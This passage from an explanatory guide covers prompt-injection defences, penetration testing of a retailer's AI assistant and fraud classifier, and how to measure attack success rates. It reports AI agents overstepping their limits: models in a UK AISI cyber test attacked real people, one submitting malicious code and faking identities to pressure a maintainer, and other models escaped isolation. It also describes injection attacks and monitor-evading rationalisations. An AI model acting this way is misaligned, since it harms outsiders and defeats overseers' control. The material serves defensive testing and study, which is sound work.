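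Map-reduce gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which may return only a harmless output, such as a number or a yes or no. A dishonest seller can still lie about its own kettle on its product page but cannot affect how the assistant reads competitors' pages. Context minimisation protects against hostile users by deleting the customer's message once the model has turned it into a database query. In the paper's example, a car buyer tries to talk a chatbot into a large discount, but the buyer's message is deleted before the model writes the quote.

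The dual-model pattern splits the work between a privileged model that plans and uses tools and a quarantined one that reads untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into labelled containers, which the privileged model can pass on but cannot open. Code-then-execute extends this pattern. In its best-known example, CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025), the privileged model writes a short program, and an interpreter made of ordinary code runs it.

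Suppose a customer writes that a kettle leaks and asks for a refund and a quieter replacement. The privileged model receives only this message. It writes a program that finds the kettle among the customer's orders, requests the refund, fetches the pages of other kettles, has the quarantined model choose the quietest, and sends the reply. As the program runs, the interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy. If a supplier's page contains an instruction to refund all orders, it may well fool the quarantined model, but that model can only return text for the reply. If the program tried to use that text as a refund amount, a policy that accepts amounts only from the order record would stop it.

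CaMeL's protection relies on the program coming from somebody trustworthy. Here the program comes from the customer's message, and a dishonest customer can ask for a refund that isn't due. The refund tool must therefore still check the order's owner, price and return date. For a furniture retailer's chatbot that can file returns, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend making sure that a customer cannot return somebody else's order.

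### Applying the privilege rule to refunds

David C recommends a simpler rule, which came from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a language model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The retailer can apply it by deciding what the author of each text would be allowed to do without the assistant.

A logged-in customer may see their own orders and request refunds for them, so the assistant may do the same after reading the customer's message. Reading the retailer's returns policy doesn't change these permissions, because the retailer's staff wrote it. A supplier may not see customers' orders or request refunds on them, so the code has to remove both permissions before it shows the assistant a supplier's page. The code should not restore them while any of the supplier's text remains in the conversation. This includes a summary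 of the page, because a hidden instruction may have survived in it.

With this rule, the assistant can still handle the leaking kettle if it requests the refund before opening any product pages. It cannot handle a customer who wants a refund only if the replacement fits the old base, because it has to read the supplier's page first. The retailer could use ordinary code to show the customer the order and the amount, with a button to confirm the refund. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired people approve unsafe actions, but a customer who confirms one refund a year is unlikely to tire of it. The button protects the customer from the supplier, but the retailer still relies on the refund tool's own checks, the cap on automatic refunds and the fraud classifier for protection from the customer.

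Limits enforced outside the model vary widely in their measured effectiveness and drawbacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a layer of permission checks outside the model that cut the success rate of AgentDojo's indirect attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. AgentDojo uses only fixed attacks, and testing against fixed attacks is also why the 12 defences had looked so strong. This is less of a problem for permission checks, because rewording an attack doesn't change what they allow. An attacker would have to find a way to do harm with permitted actions.

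*INFUSE* (2026) reports much worse results for agents that run shell commands. It tested a permission system called Progent and a simplified control based on CaMeL. In nine of ten comparisons, the attack success rate was statistically indistinguishable from the rate without the control. Progent also reduced the number of tasks agents completed by 64–75% on three of the four models with such measurements. The CaMeL-style control reduced task completion less but brought no clear benefit. Both controls were adapted for the shell, so these results do not cover the full version of either system.

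The shell is a likely reason for the poor results. A few general commands can read, copy or send almost anything, so a rule that allows useful work also allows a lot of harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker could persuade even an agent restricted to finding and moving files to move private files to a public drive. The refund tool does one thing and takes only an order and an amount, so the retailer can write a much tighter rule for it. An assistant with a general tool for running database commands would be harder to protect.

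### The comparison with Spectre and BGP

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, reply that security staff have long dealt with flaws they cannot patch. Their examples are Spectre, a family of processor flaws, and the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. In both cases, the industry blocks particular attacks where it can, makes others harder to carry out and adds further layers of defence. They recommend the same approach for AI.

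Spectre exploits a technique that makes processors faster. As *Spectre Attacks* (2018) explains, a processor predicts which instructions come next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the work leaves traces that affect how quickly later instructions run. A hostile program can measure these differences and infer secret data. Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, found no comprehensive remedy in software and concluded that untrusted code could read all the memory it shared with other code. Google stopped relying on a boundary within Chrome that its engineers could not defend, and changed the browser's security model to rely on separate processes, which the operating system keeps apart. This is a close precedent for putting limits outside a language model.

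Repairs to individual Spectre weaknesses have continued to fail. In August 2026, Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT showed that a program could interfere just after the processor had cleaned up its predictions but before the operating system used them, according to The Hacker News' *New Interrupt Injection Attack Can Bypass Spectre v2 Defenses* (2026). They read protected memory on an AMD machine with all the default defences against this type of Spectre attack switched on.

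But they read it at 5.47 bytes per second, and an attacker would need considerable skill and a program already running on the machine, whereas prompt injection needs only a sentence on a web page. Spectre defences also tend to be less disruptive. For a related flaw in Intel processors, HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short* reports a slowdown of up to 2.7% from the official fix and of 1.6% to 8.3% from software alternatives. A computer that is 3% slower can still do all its work, but a restricted agent may be unable to do some tasks. Engineers can also state exactly what a Spectre defence must prevent, which nobody can do for hidden instructions. Mcilroy and colleagues proved one Spectre defence correct for a simplified processor.

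The comparison with BGP is weaker, because a partial cure exists and the main difficulty is getting networks to use it. BGP was designed to accept networks' claims without checking them, so a network can claim to be the destination for someone else's addresses. Address owners can now publish a signed statement of which network may announce their addresses, and other networks can reject announcements that don't match. Madory and Snijders (2024), in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, report that in May 2024 these statements covered most routes for IPv4, the older and still common address type, for the first time. But Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* cites a finding that only 12.3% of networks have full protection and 36.2% do no checking. According to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026), publishing a statement carries little risk, but operators put off checking announcements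 because they fear blocking legitimate traffic.

The signed statements also leave a gap, since an attacker can copy the rightful network's number into a false route. A newer kind of record helps to check the rest of the route, but APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) reports that only about 0.5% of networks had published one by early 2026. Network operators at least know what to install, whereas developers have no equivalent of the signature to adopt against prompt injection.

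Sinha and colleagues point out that companies using language models have one advantage over network operators because they haven't yet committed themselves to insecure designs that are too widespread to replace. David C fears that they soon will. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL databases and few had protected them, and it took a decade of break-ins before safer defaults became normal. The retailer can still put the refund checks into ordinary code before it launches the assistant. Removing some of the assistant's powers will be harder once customers and staff are used to it handling any request.

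## How is a penetration test of a machine-learning system carried out?

Once the retailer has put its refund checks and permissions into ordinary code, it needs to find out whether they work. It can hire penetration testers to attack the assistant and the fraud classifier for a fixed period and report how far they got. The testers would follow the same steps as for a website. The table shows how two testers might spend ten days and what the two models add to each step.

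| Days | Step | Familiar from other tests | Added for the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Scope and rules | Systems in scope, permitted methods, emergency contacts | Unacceptable outcomes, handling of test data, limits on what the assistant can do |
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Servers, software versions, exposed services | The base model, its tools, the people whose text it reads |
| 2 | Access | Test accounts, network connection | Level of access to each model, number of queries |
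| 3–5 | Attack on the models | Very little | Jailbreaks, split refund claims, personal details from old tickets |
| 6–8 | Attack through the assistant | Refund tool, database, web server | Planted text that ends in a tool call |
| 9–10 | Report | Steps to reproduce, severity, suggested repair | Model version and settings, attempts and successes |

Ten days is too short to cover the whole threat model. This plan leaves out backdoors in the downloaded model, because the detectors for them are unreliable. It also leaves out data poisoning, because staff would have to retrain the classifier to see the effect.

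According to Fabian and Crisp, Google uses "adversarial testing" for attacks on single parts of a system, such as a search for prompts that produce bad answers, and expects product engineers to do enough of this themselves. It reserves "red teaming" for simulating a complete attack. The retailer's test falls between the two, because the testers attack each model separately and then follow the attack into the payment system, but don't test the blue team.

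### Scope

A conventional tester usually receives a list of machines and looks for a way into them. Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, starts from possible harm. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends deciding which outcomes matter and then working backwards to how an attacker could cause them.

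To choose the outcomes, they look at what the system can do and where people use it. A small model may not understand text in an encoding such as base64, so testing it with encoded attacks would waste time. Larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family were generally better at following instructions, which makes them more useful but may also make them easier to jailbreak. The same model can do more damage when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story.

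The retailer could pick five unacceptable outcomes from its threat model for the test: a refund that the rules forbid, one customer's details in another's chat, a link to a false login page, a split claim that gets past the fraud classifier, and instructions for making a poison. The payment records will show whether a forbidden refund went through. It takes judgement to decide whether an answer about cleaning products amounts to instructions for making a poison, so the retailer and the testers should write down a few acceptable and unacceptable answers beforehand.

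Without such a list, saying that an assistant was "red-teamed" means very little. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) reviewed exercises in the AI industry and found it unclear what the term covered. The paper argues that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", and it offers a bank of questions for planning an exercise. A manager who reads that the assistant passed its test should at least be able to find out whether the testers tried to get a refund from it.

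The scope also determines who should do the work. The chip maker NVIDIA, in *NVIDIA AI Red Team*, divides an assessment into reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities, model vulnerabilities, and harm and abuse. Existing security testers can probably handle the first two. Machine-learning researchers are better suited to the third, and staff who work on the responsible use of AI to the fourth. NVIDIA prefers to put these people on the same team or on neighbouring ones, and reports that they learn from each other. NVIDIA is describing its own team and doesn't compare it with other arrangements, but the advice is sensible for a small test too. The retailer could hire one web tester and one person who has trained models, and have an experienced member of its customer-service staff help them judge answers.

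### Rules of engagement

The usual rules on scope, interruptions and cleaning up still apply. But tests of a learned model can also contaminate its training data, which testers of ordinary software don't have to think about. If the testers submit 200 split claims and staff approve them, the test will have poisoned next month's classifier. The retailer should tag every test account and remove its records before retraining. It should do the same with test conversations before it next fine-tunes the assistant.

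A tester who adds a hidden instruction to a live product page may mislead real customers, so the testers should work on a copy of the document store. They should also agree on who may read the log of successful jailbreaks, because it could contain material that the retailer wants to keep its assistant from producing. A company that rents its model must check the provider's terms, since thousands of jailbreak attempts look like abuse.

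### Rules for a system that can act

Rules of engagement work because people can follow them. Testers who sign them know which systems are out of bounds and what may happen if they attack one. Unlike ordinary software, an AI agent under test can look for new targets, and it may ignore a list of forbidden ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had this problem in July 2026 while measuring how well seven models could attack simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI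 found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they had not broken out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, and adds that it no longer is. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider it soon enough as models improved.

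The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, and the actions went unnoticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the intended scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents also broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary.

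An explicit instruction not to attack would have made the attack less likely, but would not have ruled it out. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulation, starting from a summary of the agent's work just before it submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person or that the agent was on the real internet. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when they let it continue its task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

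The instruction thus prevented most attacks, but ignoring the rules in 12% of engagements would be unacceptable for a professional tester. The 25 samples are too few for a precise rate, and operators would normally put such an instruction in the system prompt or the task, where it might have more effect. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's Opus 5.5, possibly in part because it more often recognised that it was in a test.

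It is equally unsafe to rely on telling an agent that it is offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases because it left out a set of runs that had also been online. It later searched about 481 million and found no further cases as serious.

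Real isolation can fail too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cyber tests, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October, it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was ready to resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) similarly recommends narrow permissions, short-lived passwords and keys, and an emergency shutdown that staff have tried out. It also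 warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

Live monitoring is weaker if the monitor relies on the agent's explanations. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, on poor grounds, that the people it targeted were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor may accept such reasoning. They cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident of its own, in which the company's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour. A rule that blocks every connection to an unlisted address avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasons.

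The retailer's assistant is a much tamer system, with a product search and a refund tool, but it can still pay out real money during a test. The testers may also bring an AI agent of their own to write and try attacks, and that agent will resemble the ones in AISI's test much more closely than the assistant does. The rules of engagement could cover both with a clause like this:

*The assistant, and any AI agent that the testers use, may connect only to the systems on the attached list. The network enforces the list, and the testers confirm before the start that it blocks an outside address. Refunds go to a dummy account. All test passwords expire each evening. A named person watches every run and can cut its connections. The test stops at the first attempt to act outside the list.*

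Such a clause makes the test less realistic. With a dummy account, for example, the testers won't find out how the real payment company would react to a burst of refunds. The retailer can reasonably accept that and ask the payment company separately.

### Reconnaissance

On the first day, the testers look for servers, software versions and exposed services, as they would in any test. Some of what they find will be unfamiliar machine-learning tools. NVIDIA points out that MLflow, which tracks training runs and models, has no login by default. TensorBoard, which displays training progress, has no login at all, and people often start Jupyter, which runs code through a web browser, with its login switched off. These programs are safe enough on a closed network, but an outsider who can reach the retailer's Jupyter server may be able to run code alongside the fraud classifier instead of having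 to fool it.

The testers must also learn what the assistant reads and what it can do. It may well list its tools if asked, but a language model can also invent a tool that doesn't exist, so the testers should check its answers against the configuration baseline. They also note who can write each kind of text the assistant reads. For the fraud classifier, they find out which details of a claim affect the score and how soon a claimant learns the result.

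### Access and the query budget

Before a conventional test, a company decides whether to give the testers nothing, an ordinary account or the source code. When testing a model, it has more options. It can give testers only the chat window, or add the system prompt and logs, the classifier's exact scores, the parameters or the training data. With the parameters, testers can calculate gradients. If the classifier screens refund claims, exact scores show them whether each change to a claim brings them closer to success. A tester who sees only whether a refund is late learns far less from each attempt.

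Testers given only an outsider's access are at a disadvantage, because real outsiders have more than ten days and can practise elsewhere. Fabian and Crisp describe an attacker who cannot get at a social network's image filter and so tries out altered pictures on a substitute model, because attacks often transfer from one model to another. Microsoft's red team did something similar in an earlier exercise, listed in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, against a Microsoft product for running AI on local devices. The team studied a publicly available version of the model, then used software to keep altering an image until the model misclassified it, although a person could see no difference.

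Generous access therefore saves time, but it also creates risks. Anyone who takes a copy of the fine-tuned assistant may also be taking customers' addresses, because the model was trained on old tickets. The British defence institute RUSI worked with 39 experts on a matrix of access types and their risks (RUSI, 2026). The retailer can avoid most of this risk by letting the testers use the model files only on its own computers.

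The number of queries matters as much as the kind of access. The retailer could let testers score 5,000 invented claims on a private copy of the fraud classifier, which is enough to look systematically for gaps, but limit them to 20 claims through the ordinary refund process, where each attempt requires a purchase and several days of waiting. If they succeed only on the copy, the classifier has a weakness, but the purchases and the waiting still protect the retailer. If 20 real claims are enough, a fraudster could already exploit the weakness in practice.

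Messages to the assistant cost an attacker almost nothing, so the testers' time limits how many attempts they can make. Four of the five unacceptable outcomes concern the assistant. Trying 25 wordings for each outcome, ten times each, would produce 1,000 conversations. If a person needed two minutes to read each one, reading them all would take 33 hours, or more than four of the six working days the two testers have for this step.

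### Attacking the models

Software can do much of this work. Microsoft wrote PyRIT, a free framework for attacking generative models, when it had too many products to test by hand. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, it contains collections of prompts, converters that change a prompt's form, automated attack strategies, and scorers that rate the answers. A tester sets a goal and combines these parts. The software can also send the same prompt many times, which helps testers estimate how often a failure occurs.

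Garak, an open-source tool from NVIDIA, is closer to a vulnerability scanner. It sends a model a large set of prepared attacks, checks each answer with automatic detectors and lists how often each kind of attack succeeded. The retailer's testers could run garak overnight to look for known weaknesses, and use PyRIT to run attacks of their own design on the refund process. A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence of security, because defences that withstand fixed attacks often fail against attacks adapted to them.

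Neither tool has access to the retailer's returns policy or to a record of what happened to the money. An assistant may write that it has refunded €60 when it has done nothing, and a scorer that checks only the answer will count this as a successful attack. A worse mistake occurs when the assistant refuses in its answer but still calls the refund tool, because the scorer will then miss a successful attack. The testers should therefore use the payment records to check for forbidden refunds. They can check for outside links with a few lines of code, and for leaked addresses by comparing the answers with the old tickets.

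People are still needed to judge harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that a language model can score simple matters such as whether a text contains hate speech, but is less reliable in specialised fields like medicine or cybersecurity, where they turned to experts. To test an image generator for gender bias, they sent it each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. At the retailer, two people could separately judge 100 conversations by the criteria agreed earlier. If their judgements mostly match each other's and the automatic scorer's, the scorer can score the rest. If the two people disagree, the criteria need revising before anyone counts failures.

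Language can also affect the results. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The later rounds of training had used only English, but refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't assume the same for less common languages. For example, a shop with many Latvian customers would need a judge who reads Latvian.

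Each kind of input needs its own tests as well. One of Microsoft's models, which accepted both text and pictures, usually refused to help with illegal activities when the testers asked in text, but often complied when they put the instructions in a picture. If the retailer later lets customers send photographs of damaged goods, the text-only test won't cover them.

Microsoft's team also imitates users who mean no harm, which conventional testers rarely do. It has tested how chatbots respond to users who are grieving or talk of harming themselves, and it is working on guidelines for such tests with experts in psychology and medicine. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker has worked to get it. The retailer's testers could spend an hour posing as ordinary customers, including one who mentions being desperate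 about money while asking for a refund.

Testers may spend days reading violent or abusive text, so Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend mental health support and procedures that let testers stop when they need to. On a team of only two, a tester can't easily stop unless someone else is ready to take over. Automatic scoring also helps by reducing how much people have to read.

PyRIT and garak are of little use against the fraud classifier because its inputs are numbers. For that system, the testers need someone who knows how refund fraud works. They can vary the size of the claims, the time between them and the age of the account, and see which combinations get low scores. This requires a realistic idea of what a fraudster could do in practice, but not advanced mathematics.

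### Attacking through the assistant

On the sixth day, the testers turn to the system around the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the most effective attacks often combine weaknesses in several parts of a system. In one operation, their team used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions. A second prompt injection got the model to write a script that called those functions, and the script then sent out private user data. Someone who tested only the model would have seen odd answers and a script, but would not have learned that the script could run.

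A penetration test sometimes finds a flaw that does not involve the model. Microsoft's team examined a service that processed video with generative AI and found that it used an old version of FFmpeg, a common video program, with a known kind of flaw called server-side request forgery. This flaw lets an outsider make a server contact internal addresses that the outsider cannot reach directly. By uploading a specially made video file, an attacker could potentially have reached internal resources and gained higher privileges. Finding such a flaw is routine work for a conventional tester, but a team that tried only prompts would have missed it. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

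Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite researchers who worked out the content of encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. The encrypted traffic revealed the lengths of the tokens, which were enough to infer what private conversations were about. The fault lay in how the services sent the text, so changing the model would not have fixed it.

Other faults occur where ordinary code uses a model's output. NVIDIA gives the example of programs that pass a language model's output to a Python function that runs text as code, so anyone who can influence the output can run commands. The retailer's testers should trace where the assistant's output goes and ask what would happen if an attacker had written it. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise recommend assuming that a model given untrusted text may produce any output.

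This assumption can save several days because the testers don't have to persuade the assistant to make each harmful tool call. They can replace the model with a few lines of code that send the refund tool whatever they choose, such as a claim for somebody else's order, an amount above the price, or a second refund for the same item. Each call either succeeds or fails, and repeating it gives the same result. Conventional testers do much the same when a company gives them a password so they can test what lies behind the login.

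Testers should still carry out one or two complete attacks, starting with a sentence on a copied product page and ending with a tool call, because managers may dismiss a flaw that appears only when a tester has replaced the model. Such an attack also tests whether the code removes the assistant's access to orders and refunds before showing the model a supplier's text.

### The report

A conventional report gives the severity of each weakness, the steps to reproduce it and a suggested repair. Microsoft's team describes an attack in five parts: the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. It matches the methods to MITRE's two catalogues where it can. The table applies this format to the video service and to an attack that the retailer's testers might report.

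| Part | Microsoft's video service | The retailer's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | Application that processes video with generative AI | Assistant with product search and refund tool |
| Actor | Hostile user | Dishonest supplier |
| Methods | Scan the service, then upload a crafted video file | Hide an instruction in a product page, then wait for a customer to ask about the product |
| Weakness | Outdated FFmpeg with a request-forgery flaw | The model can follow text in a page, and the code lets outside links through |
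| Impact | Higher privileges within the system | A customer gives a password to a false login page |

Separating the weakness from the impact is useful because one attack may exploit several weaknesses, each of which may need more than one repair. The retailer could remove outside links from answers, check product pages before adding them to the document store, or do both. "Actor" is a better word than "attacker" because it includes the desperate customer who only wanted a refund.

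The steps to reproduce an attack need more detail than usual. Besides the settings in the configuration baseline, testers should record the documents the assistant had retrieved and the number of attempts and successes. Even then, a finding about a model leaves more questions open than one about ordinary software. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a tester who has found a harmful prompt may not know how likely it is to work again, why it worked, or which other prompts would do the same. Blocking that one prompt is therefore unlikely to fix much of the problem.

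Suppose the testers report that the refund tool accepts a second refund for the same kettle, that the assistant passed on a supplier's link in 7 of 50 attempts, and that it explained how to make a poison in 2 of 200. A developer can correct the refund tool and add a test so that the fault doesn't return. A rule in ordinary code will prevent harm from the links, although the model will still follow the supplier's instructions. Neither kind of fix will work for the poison instructions. The retailer can reduce the risk by adding a filter or restricting the assistant to fewer topics, but a manager will have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

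These results apply to the versions that the testers attacked. The retailer retrains its fraud classifier every month, so the findings about split claims may be out of date within weeks. It should keep the test claims and prompts, along with the method for judging the results, and repeat the tests after every retraining and every change to the system prompt or tools. The repeated tests will show whether an old attack has started working again, but they won't reveal new kinds of attack.

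## How do you measure an attack that works only some of the time?

A software exploit usually works every time against a given version of a program or never, whereas attacks on a language model often work only some of the time. If the retailer's assistant explains how to make a poison in 2 of 200 attempts, the attack success rate is 1% per attempt. An attacker can resend a message that fails, so the retailer needs to know how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once. A manager who sees only the 1% rate could mistake it for a pass.

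If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 2% and k = 100, 0.98^100 is about 0.13, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The table gives this chance for some other values of p and k.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
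|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

When each try has a low chance of success, allowing a tenth as many tries helps about as much as making the model ten times harder to fool. The retailer can limit messages per account, but an attacker with ten accounts can send ten times as many.

Small percentage improvements can also matter more than they seem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection in the company's own tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate per query fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. By the formula, an attacker with 100 tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once against the earlier model and a 19% chance against GPT-6 Astra. With 1,000 tries, the chance against GPT-6 Astra rises to 88%.

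### What a clean test can rule out

If testers make 300 tries and never succeed, the true success rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which n tries would all fail 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3/n. After 300 failed tries, the bound is about 1%, so the retailer can't rule out a rate just under 1%. At that rate, an attacker who also made 300 tries would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

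Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 attempts without a success, or 100 hours of reading at two minutes per conversation. The success rate is similarly uncertain when a few attempts succeed. The 2 successes in 200 attempts are compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

### Tries are rarely independent

Both calculations assume that tries are independent and have the same chance of success. In practice, a model may comply with some requests fairly often and with others never. Suppose half of the testers' poison requests succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 2%, but if an attacker sends each request 100 times, only 49% of the requests will succeed at least once. The 87% from the formula applies to an attacker who will accept any poison and picks a request at random for each try. Whoever runs the test therefore has to decide which of these attackers the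 retailer is worried about.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found this unevenness in two Llama 2 models. Each of 100 harmful prompts was sent 49 times under each of 49 settings. The share of single tries that succeeded stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to work on a given try, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which becomes large over many tries. Two settings can therefore look equally safe when each prompt is tried once but differ a good deal against an attacker who keeps trying.

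Learning has the opposite effect. The adaptive attackers who broke published defences used each refusal to improve the next attempt, so a formula based on the first try underestimates their chance of success.

Dependence between tries also weakens the evidence from a test with no successes. If the retailer's testers send 25 wordings ten times each without success, 3/n gives a bound of 1.2%. But if a wording nearly always gets the same result, the repeats add little, and the bound is closer to 3/25, or 12%. Testers with a fixed number of tries usually learn more from new wordings than from repeats, though they need some repeats to see how much the results vary for the same wording.

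### The agent-hijacking tests

The choice of attacks can matter more than the number of tries. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests from January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Hijacking" means making an agent take harmful actions through indirect prompt injection. The staff used AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, to test agents based on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the models most resistant to hijacking.

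Together with red teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute, they wrote new attacks for this model using a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack had succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked on the travel, chat and banking tasks, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system an agent works in.

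More repetitions of the old attacks would only have measured the 11% more precisely. The 3/n bound has the same limitation, because it covers only attacks like the ones in the test.

CAISI also measured repeated attempts at five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger, through running a malicious program, to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, the rate after 25 tries would have been practically 100%, so some attacks must have failed almost every time.

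The average also hides which tasks succeeded. Running the malicious program often succeeded, and it can enable further attacks. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often, but CAISI warns against ignoring it because it would do much more damage than a stray e-mail. A single rate for the retailer's assistant would mix forbidden refunds with rude answers, so the retailer should report a separate rate for each unacceptable outcome. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now two years old and its figures are no guide to current agents, but the same questions apply to them.

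### When can two rates be compared?

A company choosing between two models will want to compare their attack success rates, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. The term "attack success rate" is misleading because researchers usually report the share of goals that an attacker reached, not the share of attempts that worked. Researchers can therefore raise the rate just by allowing more attempts per goal.

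One of the paper's examples is a comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model. GCG, which uses gradients to compute a string of characters to add to the prompt, had a reported success rate of 31%. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, had a reported rate of 89%. But GCG got one answer per prompt, while Generation Exploitation got 392 and counted the best. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but we can't tell from this comparison.

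Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 harmful prompts, with no jailbreak added, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either, but anyone who sells the retailer a sophisticated attack tool should be able to show that it works better than repeating plain prompts.

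The goals have to match too. Some of the 160 prompts in the earlier study, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, were not harmful by any reasonable standard. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. A model that answered the other nine would score poorly, even though it may have done nothing wrong.

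Even one developer's figures may not be comparable over time. OpenAI warns that its policies, datasets and grading software change, so readers should generally not compare scores from older system cards with the latest ones. The retailer will have to test both candidates itself, with the same goals, number of attempts and settings, and with a judge whose errors it has measured on each candidate.

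### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

The judge is the person or software that decides whether an attack succeeded. Suppose the true success rate is a, and the judge recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes. The measured rate m will then average t × a + f × (1 − a).

Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because its error rates can differ between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on both systems succeed half the time and the judge is right in 80% of cases on each, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. On the first system, the judge recognises 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures. On the second, it recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures. Such differences do occur in practice. In an earlier study, two judges often mistook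 a safe way of responding that was peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer.

If the retailer knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the equation for the true rate: a = (m − f) / (t − f). Suppose the judge flags 60 of 1,000 test conversations as containing instructions for a poison, a measured rate of 6%. On conversations that staff labelled by hand, it flagged 90% of the successful attacks and 2% of the harmless answers. The corrected rate is (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 4.5%.

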